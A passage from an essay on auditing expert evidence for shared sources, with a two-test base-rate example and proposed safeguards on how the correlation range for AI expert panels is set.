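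An honest audit also protects a well-founded consensus. Yousif and colleagues cite a study in which more than 80% of the blogs denying climate change relied on one writer who had done no relevant research. In an audit, most of those blogs would count as roughly one source, while scientists who had gathered separate data would keep much more of their weight.

Readers often underestimate such separate evidence. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2024) describe a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have and two independent tests for it. Of the babies who test positive on the first test, 70% have the trait, compared with 20% for the second. People asked how likely a baby who tests positive on both is to have the trait tend to answer 14%, 20%, 45%, 70% or 76%. The correct answer is 98.3%, because each positive result alone raises the probability far above the starting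 rate of 1%. A rule that discounts shared sources should therefore also require telling readers when two groups reached a similar answer from unrelated evidence, and how much stronger that makes the case.

Fixed rules can still fail, because whoever sets the range for ρ may know from AI experts' published views which way the panel will lean. A company could also choose a range so wide that no panel ever settles anything. Both kinds of manipulation would be harder if the range were based on correlations measured in earlier panels and someone with no stake in the decision had to approve any departure from them. This advice borrows from research practice, and nobody has yet tested whether it restrains a developer or government that wants to ignore a panel.
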